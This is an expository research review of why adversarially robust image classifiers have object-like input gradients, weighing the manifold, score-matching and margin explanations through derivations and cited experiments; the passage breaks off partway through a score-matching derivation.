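# Why robust image classifiers have object-like gradients: what three explanations share and which tests separate them

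## What is seen in the gradients of robust classifiers?

The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

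The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of an output with respect to each pixel, so each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel alone gets brighter.

In a made-up example with two pixels, the cat logit is 3x₁ + x₂ and the dog logit is x₁ + 2x₂. For a picture with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, the logits are 2.8 and 1.6, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.77, and the loss for the label "cat" is 0.26. The input gradient of the cat logit is (3, 1), and the input gradient of the loss is (−0.46, 0.23). Brightening the second pixel therefore raises the cat logit but makes "cat" less probable, because it raises the dog logit by more. The choice of which output to differentiate can matter a good deal, and the score-matching account depends on this choice.

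The logit gradient is the same for every picture in the toy case, but in a deep network it varies from one picture to the next. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Its input gradient has one entry for each value, so it can be displayed as a picture, called a saliency map or sensitivity map.

### How a classifier becomes robust

Changes to the pixels that no person would notice can make an ordinary network misclassify a picture with high confidence. A robust classifier keeps most of its accuracy under such changes, up to a certain size. Researchers usually measure this size by the Euclidean length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) or by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm).

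Write L(x, y) for the cross-entropy loss on picture x with label y, f(x) for the network's output, and η for random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give the three training losses below. The formula for randomized smoothing follows Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

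- **Adversarial training** minimises the average of max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all changes δ no longer than a radius ε. The network learns from the worst nearby version of each picture.
- **Noise training** minimises the average of L(x + η, y). The network learns from randomly disturbed pictures.
- **The gradient-norm penalty** minimises the average of L(x, y) + λ‖∇f(x)‖², where ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to the pixels. The constant λ sets the price of a steep response.
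- **Randomized smoothing** replaces f(x) by the average of f(x + η) over many draws of η. It acts when the classifier is in use and has no training loss of its own.

No formula gives the maximum in adversarial training directly, so people usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back inside the permitted radius after each step. Randomized smoothing also needs an approximation, by sampling, but it guarantees that the prediction stays constant within a computable ℓ2 distance of the input.

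Noise training and randomized smoothing are often used together, since a network classifies noisy copies of an image better if it was trained on them. As a result, the two names get mixed up, and Srinivas and colleagues list the noise-training loss under "randomized smoothing". But a noise-trained network can be used without averaging over noisy copies, and averaging can also be applied after ordinary training. Srinivas and colleagues also train some models with a smoothness penalty on the squared difference between f(x + η) and f(x), which is related to the gradient-norm penalty.

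### The original observations

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly studied how adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, but they also plotted the input gradient of the loss for standard and adversarially trained networks. They used three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a reduced ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and crab. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would pick out in the picture. For the photographs, the only processing was to clip values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescale the rest for display.

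Tsipras and colleagues credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with the earlier finding that networks trained with a gradient penalty on digits and characters have more human-aligned gradients. Other researchers have also observed the effect. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that the sensitivity maps of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, capture visibly larger structures than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

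Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory", but they suggested a reason why the gradients look like objects. People do not react to tiny pixel changes, so a network that has learned not to react to them should end up closer to human vision. This seems to explain why the noise disappears, but not why the remaining sensitivity has the shape of the object. Ignoring small changes is not enough to produce that shape, because a network that gave the same answer for every picture would also ignore them, and its gradient would be zero everywhere.

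In the same work, the researchers also followed the gradient uphill in the loss from a test image, going much further than the radius used in training. On the reduced ImageNet, they went to an ℓ2 distance of 40, compared with 1 in training. The resulting image looked like a noisy copy of the original when the network was standard, but often looked like a member of a different class when it was robust.

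Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate images. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images and drew a blurry seed from it. They then changed the seed by projected gradient descent to lower the loss for that class, taking 60 steps within an ℓ2 distance of 40 for ImageNet. This produced a recognisable picture of the class, even though the network was trained only to classify and was right just 45% of the time. Small variations on the method filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution images and turned sketches into something like photographs.

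The ImageNet samples reached an Inception Score of 259, ahead of the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score is higher when a separate network classifies the images with confidence. The samples did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to transfer from one network to another, so a score based on another network's confidence probably overstates their quality. The Fréchet distance is therefore the safer guide. The robust gradient adds convincing features of a class, but the resulting images are still some way from the distribution of real ones.

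In one of their failure cases, a classifier trained to be robust under the ℓ∞ norm on horses and zebras seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and following its gradient did not turn zebras into horses as intended. A robust gradient shows whatever evidence the network relies on. That evidence is usually the object, but the training loss does not require it to be.

### Three phenomena under one name

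Kaur and colleagues, who saw the same kind of image synthesis in smoothed networks, coined the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" for it. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use the term for the gradients themselves. Srinivas and colleagues noticed the drift and separated three phenomena, before choosing to keep the one name for all of them:

- **Feature highlighting:** the input gradient of a robust model, taken at a given picture, marks the relevant features and passes over the irrelevant ones.
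- **Generation:** repeated steps along a robust model's gradient produce an image of the target class.
- **Sharper averaged maps:** the average of the gradients at many noisy copies of a picture looks cleaner than the gradient at the picture itself.

The averaged maps are the oldest of these findings, and they do not need a robustly trained network. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed that an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier's derivative with respect to a single pixel can change sharply along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. If most of the visible noise in a map comes from such changes, averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image should remove it. In their tests, about 50 copies were enough, with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. They judged the maps by eye because there was no agreed measure of quality. Adding noise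 during training also cleaned up the maps, and combining it with averaging gave the best results.

The average of a logit's gradients over noisy inputs equals the gradient of the average logit, so a SmoothGrad map is, apart from sampling error, the exact input gradient of the logit after randomized smoothing. In that sense, these averaged maps are also gradients of a robust model, one that was smoothed after training.

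An account may explain one of the three phenomena and fail on another. A description of how a classifier behaves at real images and very close to them could be enough to explain feature highlighting. Generation is harder to explain, because the ImageNet procedure starts from a blurry seed and may travel more than thirteen times the training radius of 3, through inputs unlike anything in the training set, and the gradient has to remain useful all the way. An account based on what robust training does to the weights cannot explain the averaged maps of a standard network.

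Even a model that is not robust can be used to generate coherent images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, did this with ordinary CLIP models, which learn to match images with text and are easy to fool. They wrote the image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224, optimised all the components together, and averaged over random shifts and pixel noise. Optimising the pixels directly with the same kind of model gave only noise-like patterns. So a network's raw gradient can look meaningless even when the network holds enough information about appearance to guide image generation. Successful generation by such a procedure is therefore weak evidence about what the raw gradient looks like.

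Training a network to have aligned gradients can also make it robust. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, trained student networks on natural images only, with an extra term that pushed their input gradients towards those of a robust teacher, and the students became robust. Ganz and colleagues later trained directly for aligned gradients and also obtained robustness. These results rule out the idea that object-like gradients are an accidental by-product of adversarial training, but they do not show why aligned gradients and robustness are connected.

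"Looks like the object" is a loose description, and much of the early evidence consisted of pictures. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) already warned that claims of human alignment rested mostly on visualisations. It is also easy to confuse a gradient's sparsity with its resemblance to the object. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, found that stronger ℓ∞ adversarial training concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, while ℓ2 adversarial training did not do so in their comparison. Santurkar and colleagues synthesised their images with ℓ2-trained networks, so a gradient can evidently carry the features of an object without being especially sparse.

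The properties of the maps also don't all improve together. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared standard and ℓ∞-trained networks on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training raised the Gini index, a measure of how concentrated the map is, from 0.49 to 0.68. But the maps became somewhat less stable relative to the network's output, meaning they could change noticeably while the logits barely changed.

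Researchers already build on the finding that robust classifiers have object-like gradients, although the cause of these gradients is still in dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as motivation for using the internal features of robust networks to find meaningful changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer an image generator, because the classifier's gradients are expected to add visually convincing features.

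### Three accounts of the same pictures

In the manifold account, robust training removes sensitivity to changes that lead away from the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which real images are assumed to lie, so the remaining gradient points along directions in which real images vary. In the score-matching account, a classifier implicitly contains a model of how probable different images are, and robust training brings its gradient closer to the score, the gradient of the log density of the data. In the margin account, robust training moves the decision boundary away from the data, and when the boundary is far away, the gradient has to line up with the image.

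Suppose the input gradient of a new robust network, plotted at a photograph of a bird, shows the outline of a bird. All three accounts predict this. The manifold account predicts it because outlines of birds are among the things that vary across real images. The score-matching account predicts it because changing the outline changes how probable the picture is as a picture of a bird. The margin account predicts it because, on that account, the gradient resembles the input image.

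The familiar pictures of object-like gradients are about equally likely under all three explanations, so they are little evidence for one over another, no matter how many datasets they appear on. Telling the explanations apart requires a case where the directions of real variation, the gradient of the log density and the image itself do not align, and a measurement precise enough to show which one the classifier's gradient follows.

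## What does the manifold account claim?

A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixel values, and almost every choice of values looks like static. Handwritten digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and a few numbers, such as slant and stroke thickness, describe most of the differences between them. The data manifold is the smooth surface formed by the pictures you get as these numbers vary. If a picture has d pixel values, the space of possible pictures has d dimensions, but the manifold has only k dimensions if k numbers are enough to locate a picture on it.

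Close to any one image x, the manifold is nearly flat, and the flat space that touches it there is the tangent space. It contains the small changes that turn x into another plausible image, such as a slightly steeper slant. Changes at right angles to the tangent space are "off-manifold" and lead to pictures unlike the data. Every change v splits in exactly one way into a tangent part Pv and an off-manifold part v − Pv, where P is the projection matrix for the tangent space at x. The tangent fraction of an input gradient g is

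‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

which is 1 if the gradient lies in the tangent space and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

Even a gradient unrelated to the data has a tangent fraction above 0. On average, a random vector's squared length is spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, k of which lie in the tangent space. The expected square of the tangent fraction is therefore k/d, and the chance level is about √(k/d). For k = 10 and d = 1,024, this is about 0.1. If k equaled d, every vector would have a tangent fraction of 1, so the measure is only useful when k is much smaller than d.

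Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that the idea of a data manifold stops being useful when the training examples are too sparse. They prove that, under certain constraints, the most robust classifier for such data is one whose gradient is proportional to the input. The data manifold is different from the "perceptual manifold" in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which is the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not they look like real images.

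### Measured tangent fractions

Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues created a dataset with a known manifold for *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022). They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST digits. Its encoder network compresses each image into a code of ten numbers, and its decoder network turns the code back into an image. They then decoded random codes into new digits and labelled these with an auxiliary classifier. Every image in the resulting dataset, MNIST32, is an output of the decoder, so the decoder's derivatives with respect to the ten code numbers span the tangent space exactly.

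This approach doesn't work as well for photographs, because realistic samples need very long codes. For CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, the researchers instead passed the real pictures through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions. The resulting tangent spaces are only estimates of those of the real pictures, and errors in these estimates can distort the tangent fraction.

On MNIST32, the mean tangent fraction of the logit gradient was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for an ℓ2 adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also raised the fraction on CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retina photographs. These differences are large, but robust gradients still lie partly outside the manifold's tangent space. The tangent fraction is a ratio of lengths, so a gradient with a fraction of 0.68 has 46% of its squared length in the tangent space and 54% outside it.

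Bordt and colleagues also tracked the tangent fraction during training. In a standard network, it started at chance, rose quickly early on, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this fall. They showed that good accuracy does not guarantee alignment by constructing a maximum-margin classifier with no test errors whose gradient is at right angles to the manifold for about half the data.

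To find out what people see, they asked 30 students to compare pairs of maps, with "similar" as a permitted answer:

| Comparison | Decisions | Higher tangent fraction preferred | Lower preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32: tangent part against off-manifold part | 600 | 580 | 0 |
| MNIST32: two maps of one image, mean fractions 0.38 and 0.32 | 600 | 315 | 143 |
| CIFAR-10: gradient times image against plain gradient, mean fractions 0.43 and 0.27 | 300 | 217 | 36 |

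The digit results are good evidence that tangent directions look more orderly to people. But the students judged which map was "more structured", and even a random vector from the tangent space, unrelated to the classifier, looks structured. In the version published in 2023, Bordt and colleagues described the same answers as judgements of perceptual alignment, which is a stronger interpretation. In the CIFAR-10 task, participants did judge which map better highlighted the object, but the preferred map was the gradient multiplied by the image, so some of its resemblance to the object may have come directly from the image.

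Training can also raise the tangent fraction deliberately. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured it for two standard face classifiers, using the decoder of a large image generator to estimate the tangent spaces. They found values of about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above chance. They then fine-tuned the classifiers with an extra reward for a high tangent fraction. In one series of models, the fraction rose from 0.175 to 0.406 and the gradients showed more recognisable features, without any robust training. This fits the manifold account, but the reward pushed the gradients towards directions that look structured anyway.

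### One quantity with two names

Srinivas and colleagues connected the tangent fraction to robustness. Take a single output f of a network, with gradient g at the image x. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and let Q = I − P be the projection onto the off-manifold directions. They measure off-manifold robustness by the ratio

R = E[(f(x + Qu) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

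where E is the average over the noise. A small R means that the off-manifold part of the noise does little to the output. They measure on-manifold alignment by

A = ‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖²,

the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. This equals 1 minus the square of the tangent fraction. Their Theorem 1 is that R approaches A as σ goes to 0. The proof takes four steps:

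1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u, the sum over pixels of each gradient entry times the noise in that pixel.
2. The noise in different pixels is independent, so the cross terms in (g·u)² average to zero. What remains is σ² times the sum of the squared gradient entries, or σ²‖g‖². This is the denominator of R.
3. For the numerator, replace u by Qu. An orthogonal projection can move from one side of a dot product to the other, so g·(Qu) = (Qg)·u. By the calculation in step 2, the average of its square is σ²‖Qg‖².
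4. In the ratio, σ² cancels and leaves ‖Qg‖² / ‖g‖². Since Qg = g − Pg, this is A.

The proof works for any differentiable function with a non-zero gradient and for any subspace, so f need not be a trained classifier and the subspace need not relate to images. A researcher who finds that a robust network hardly reacts to small off-manifold noise, and also that its gradient lies close to the tangent space, has therefore measured the same property twice. Off-manifold robustness to small noise can't be the cause of this gradient alignment, although Zaher and colleagues describe it as the mechanism that forces the gradients towards the manifold. For larger noise, robustness and alignment can differ, depending on how curved the manifold and the network's response are.

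The theorem can also be applied to the MNIST32 numbers as an illustration. A tangent fraction of 0.68 gives R = 0.54, so off-manifold noise still causes more than half of the mean squared change in the output, because there are 1,014 off-manifold directions and only ten tangent ones. Per direction, the mean squared response is about 87 times as large along the manifold as off it, compared with about 11 times for the standard network, which has a tangent fraction of 0.31.

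The account makes two empirical claims, which Srinivas and colleagues state as separate hypotheses. The training hypothesis is that robust training makes a network insensitive to off-manifold changes. The perception hypothesis is that people see a gradient as aligned if and only if it lies on the manifold. In both hypotheses, the manifold is narrower than the data manifold.

### The signal manifold

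In photographs of cats and dogs taken in the same range of places, the background varies a lot but doesn't help to tell the animals apart. Changing the background moves the image along the data manifold, so a gradient full of background detail could have a tangent fraction of 1 without showing the animal. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a mask to divide each picture into a signal and a distractor. The distractor consists of the pixels whose distribution is independent of the label, and the signal is the rest. They choose the mask that makes the signal as small as possible. The signal manifold is the surface on which the signal varies.

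Theorem 2 is that the input gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on the signal manifold. A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true density p(x|i) of the images in each class i and applies Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, it gives class i the probability p(i|x) = p(x|i) / Σⱼ p(x|j). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the log-probability gradient:

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j).

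The terms on the right are the scores of the classes. Each is tangent to the data manifold, so their combination is too. On the distractor pixels, the scores of all classes have the same entries, d(x). The right-hand side there is d(x) − Σⱼ p(j|x) d(x), which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so only the signal part is left.

Two steps in this argument need extra assumptions. The first is the claim that the scores are tangent to the manifold. If images lay exactly on the manifold, the density would be zero everywhere else and the classifier would be undefined there, so Srinivas and colleagues work with slightly noisy images. With noise, however, each class's score also has a part that points back towards the manifold, and Bordt and colleagues show that this part can be large. If the density falls off in the same way for every class, this part depends only on the distance to the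 manifold and cancels in the difference between scores. The theorem can therefore hold for log-probability gradients even where the individual scores are not tangent.

The other assumption is that a distractor independent of the label contributes equally to every class score. This can fail. Suppose two species differ only in how dark their fur is, and the lighting varies from picture to picture. The brightness of the background is independent of the species, so the background counts as a distractor. But a mid-grey animal against a bright background probably has dark fur, and one against a dim background probably has light fur. The optimal classifier therefore uses the background, and its gradient there isn't zero. For the theorem to hold, the background must also be independent of the label once the animal's pixels are known.

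For many datasets the distinction makes no difference. Plain MNIST has no distractor, because the background is always empty. In a large dataset with many varied classes, the background usually carries some information about the class, so the whole image is signal. Srinivas and colleagues accept that in such cases even an optimal classifier's gradient can't be expected to pick out the object.

### Why an even-handed penalty could have an uneven effect

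The usual robustness methods don't take the manifold into account. The gradient-norm penalty, for example, penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the penalty λ‖g‖² splits into λ‖Pg‖² + λ‖Qg‖². Sensitivity along the manifold helps the network tell the training images apart, so reducing it raises the classification loss. Off-manifold sensitivity doesn't help with this, because the training images never vary in those directions, so it can shrink without raising the loss.

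For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the second pixel is black (x₂ = 0) in every training picture, and the classifier's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The classification loss depends only on w₁, while the penalty is λ(w₁² + w₂²). Training with the penalty therefore sends w₂ to zero and w₁ to a value that balances the loss against the penalty, so the gradient (w₁, w₂) ends up in the tangent space. The other methods also favor w₂ = 0. The worst change of length ε shifts the output by ε√(w₁² + w₂²), and Gaussian noise shifts it randomly, with standard deviation σ√(w₁² + w₂²). For a given w₁, both quantities are smallest when w₂ is zero.

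A deep network may not be able to adjust the two kinds of sensitivity separately, and Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof for this case. Their main evidence comes from measurements on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks with the gradient-norm penalty, with noise training and with ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder with a 128-number code to estimate the manifold's tangent spaces. They then measured how much the networks' outputs changed under random perturbations of a fixed size, either along the estimated manifold or off it.

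All three methods gave curves of the same shape. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Past a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. At intermediate strengths, the gradients were most similar to an independent estimate of the score.

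The argument predicts the steep drop in accuracy, because a network that ignores changes along the manifold can't separate the classes. The flat stretch before the drop is better evidence for the training hypothesis, since a general loss of sensitivity would have lowered both curves from the start. But the autoencoder was trained on whole pictures, so the curves are evidence about the data manifold. The evidence for the signal manifold comes from a separate experiment on digits with an added letter, in which the robust network was relatively insensitive to noise on the letter.

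The crossing of the curves means only that alignment has risen above chance. A short calculation shows that, for small perturbations of equal length, a single output is equally sensitive on and off the manifold when the tangent fraction is √(k/d), the level expected by chance. The standard networks should therefore have started below chance, but Bordt and colleagues found standard CIFAR-10 gradients above it. Differences in measurement might explain this. The curves were based on finite perturbations and the network's outputs for all classes, while Bordt and colleagues used the gradient of a single logit and different autoencoders.

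One result doesn't fit the idea that a classifier can lose off-manifold sensitivity without losing accuracy. When Peng and colleagues raised the tangent fraction of their face classifier to 0.406, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. Perhaps their estimated tangent spaces left out directions that matter for telling faces apart, or the extra reward made training harder. Either way, off-manifold sensitivity as researchers measure it is not always useless.

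### Sensitivity left over from initialisation

On the manifold account, standard networks have so much off-manifold sensitivity, even though it doesn't help them fit the data, because training leaves it as it was at random initialization. In the two-pixel example, w₂ starts at a random value and, without a penalty, never changes, because its updates are proportional to x₂, which is always zero. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that the same happens in a simple neural network.

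The network has m hidden units and computes N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0). The data lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, and training changes only the weight vectors wᵢ. For a training image x, the derivative of N with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx if the unit is active and zero if it isn't. Each gradient-descent step therefore adds only multiples of training images to wᵢ, all of which lie in the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training.

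The input gradient at x is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, so its off-subspace part is a sum of untouched random vectors. If a of the m units are active and the initial weights have standard deviation β, its length is about

β √(a(d − k) / m).

Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true length is within a factor of √2 of the formula's value. With the usual β = 1/√d, half the units active, d = 1,024 and k = 10, that value is 0.70. An off-subspace change of length 1.4 can therefore move the output by about 1, while an image with pixel values around 1 has length 32. A person would see such a change as faint static.

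Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplies the leftover part by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. This can be slow at ordinary settings. For example, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, 61% of the leftover part would remain after 50,000 steps.

This mechanism explains well why the tangent fraction in MNIST32 starts at chance, but not why it later falls. If the off-manifold part stayed fixed while the network learned to separate the digits, the fraction should rise and then level off. Something in standard training must therefore add off-manifold sensitivity. One candidate is curvature, since a direction that is off-manifold at one image can be tangent at another, and training on the second image then changes the response at the first. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Another candidate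 is the optimiser, because the proof covers only plain and stochastic gradient descent. Bordt and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately and can therefore move the weights out of the data subspace.

The theory suggests a way to test the manifold account without any robust training: shrink the initial weights. Melamed and colleagues have done part of this test. They divided the initial first-layer weights of a three-layer network by various factors and trained it as usual, on random points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent. With smaller initial weights, attacks that were unrestricted or off the subspace needed a larger change to alter the prediction. Attacks within the subspace needed about the same change as with larger initial weights.

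They did not report tangent fractions for these networks or ask people to judge the gradients. A proposed extension is to do both for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent on data from a known subspace. The manifold account predicts that the gradients will look more like the digits as the initial weights shrink. If the tangent fraction rises close to 1 and the gradients still don't look like digits, that would be evidence against the perception hypothesis, at least for data without distractors. If the gradients do look more like digits, the result would be harder to interpret, because the unrestricted attacks show that smaller initial weights also increase the input-space margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. To provide evidence against the margin account, the experiment would have to compare networks with similar margins and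 different tangent fractions.

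## What does the score-matching account claim?

The score at an image singles out the small changes that make it more plausible, whereas the tangent space contains the small changes that keep it plausible. If p(x) is the density of the data at the image x, the score is the vector ∇log p(x), and its entry for a pixel is the rate at which the log density rises as that pixel gets brighter. The class score sᵢ(x) = ∇log p(x|i) uses only the density of images in class i. For a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the score is (m − x)/v, which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it.

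Nobody can write down the density of photographs, but denoising gives a way to estimate its score. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to clean images x₀. The density p_σ(x) of the noisy images is an average of bell curves, one centred on each possible x₀. Differentiating one of these curves multiplies it by (x₀ − x)/σ². Dividing the result by p_σ(x) leaves an average over the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is. So

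∇log p_σ(x) = (E[x₀|x] − x) / σ²,

where E[x₀|x] is the expected clean image, which is what a perfect denoiser returns. Take a single pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and noise with σ = 0.25. If the noisy value is 0.7, the clean value was 1 with probability 0.96, so the score is (0.96 − 0.7)/0.0625, or about 4.2. The score therefore looks like the correction a denoiser would make to the picture, with visible edges and textures.

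Srinivas and colleagues took their independent estimate of the score from diffusion models, which contain a trained denoiser and generate images by removing noise in steps. The estimate depends on σ, and before comparing any classifiers, they chose the values that gave the best-looking scores.

### Logits as log densities

A classifier's only task is to output p(i|x), but its logits can also define a density over images. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, set

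p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z,

where fᵢ is the logit of class i and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives p(i|x), and Z cancels, which leaves exactly the softmax formula. If the classes are equally common, log p(x|i) equals fᵢ(x) plus a constant. The constant disappears on differentiation, so the logit gradient ∇fᵢ(x) is the class score of this implicit density.

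Based on this, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) hypothesized in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that saliency maps made from logit gradients look structured to the extent that the implicit density resembles the real one. They also conjectured that training the implicit density would have similar effects to adversarial training. The score-matching account of robust classifiers is the converse claim that robust training improves the implicit density.

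The formula for p(x, i) is a definition that applies to any logits, however badly the resulting density fits real images. In ordinary networks, it fits them badly. Srinivas and Fleuret found that their ordinary network gave noisy images a higher implicit density than real ones. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that adversarial images are also very likely under the implicit density when the attack raises the loss without targeting a particular wrong class.

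### What the predictions leave undetermined

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies every term of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities don't change, so the loss and its gradient don't either. But every logit gradient changes by ∇g(x), which can be any pattern.

In the two-pixel example from the beginning, the cat logit was 3x₁ + x₂ and the dog logit was x₁ + 2x₂. Adding g = −3x₁ − x₂ to both makes the cat logit zero everywhere and the dog logit −2x₁ + x₂. The predicted probability of cat is still 0.77, but the gradient of the cat logit has changed from (3, 1) to (0, 0). Two networks can therefore make the same predictions on every possible image even though only one has object-like logit gradients.

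The account therefore comes in two versions. The strong score account says that the logit gradients of a robust classifier equal the class scores, ∇fᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x). The weak score account says only that the log-probability gradient, which g can't affect, equals the difference of class scores already derived for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, write this difference more compactly as sᵢ(x) − ∇log p(x), since the weighted average of the class scores is the overall score. With two classes, it becomes (1 − p(i|x)) (sᵢ(x) − sⱼ(x)). The factor 1 − p(i|x) goes to zero as the classifier becomes certain of class i, so the log-probability gradient may be tiny at a clear photograph of a cat. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that leftover noise from training can then swamp it.

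The weak account's empirical claim is that robust training brings the log-probability gradient closer to this Bayes-optimal value. This is nearly the signal-manifold form of the manifold account, since the proof that the distractor cancels starts from the same difference of class scores. However, the signal manifold only restricts the gradient to a set of directions, while the weak account specifies the whole vector. A gradient confined to the animal but with the wrong pattern inside its outline would fit the signal-manifold account and contradict the weak account. The strong account differs from both because a class score also has entries for the background, and nothing cancels them.

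The strong account is also hard to reconcile with how networks are trained. Adversarial training and noise training use losses that depend only on the softmax probabilities, so the choice of g does not affect them. A short calculation, which does not come from the published work, shows how gradient descent affects the logits when the loss leaves g open. The last layer computes logit i as wᵢ·h(x) plus a constant, where h(x) is the vector of features from the layer below. Adding one vector to every wᵢ shifts all logits equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore has no slope in that direction, so plain or stochastic gradient descent never changes the sum of the wᵢ, while weight decay shrinks it. If the sum is close to zero, the logit gradients of all C classes add up to roughly zero at every image, whereas class scores generally do not.

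If such a network also had Bayes-optimal probabilities, its logit gradient would be

∇fᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) − (1/C) Σⱼ sⱼ(x),

the class score minus the plain average of all class scores. Whatever the classes have in common cancels here too, including a distractor that adds the same entries to every class score. Unlike the log-probability gradient, this vector doesn't vanish when the classifier is certain, which may be one reason why logit gradients make better pictures. The calculation fails for Adam, because of its separate step sizes, and for penalties that act on the logits directly.

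Srinivas and colleagues took gradients before the softmax, so their comparison with the score is relevant to the strong account. On CIFAR-10, they mainly compared the overall score with the sum of the logit gradients over all ten classes. If their training met the conditions above, that sum depends on the last layer only through what remains of its random initial weights. Any resemblance to the score would then come from the features, not the class densities. They also compared the gradient of the predicted class with a class-conditional score and saw no qualitative difference, so the main finding does not depend on using the sum.

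### Training a network to match the score

A direct way to test the account is to change how well the implicit density fits the data and see whether the gradients change with it. Score matching, introduced by Aapo Hyvärinen in 2005, minimises the average of ½‖s_θ(x) − s(x)‖², where s_θ is the model's score and s is the true one. The true score is unknown, but it can be eliminated:

1. Expanding the square gives ½‖s_θ‖² − s_θ·s + ½‖s‖². The last term doesn't depend on the model.
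2. The average of s_θ·s over the data is the integral of s_θ·∇p, because p times ∇log p is ∇p.
3. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to s_θ and changes the sign. This leaves the average of the sum of ∂s_θ/∂xₖ over all pixels k, which is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the model's log density.

The objective is then, up to a constant, the average over the data of

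½‖∇log p_θ(x)‖² + trace(∇²log p_θ(x)).

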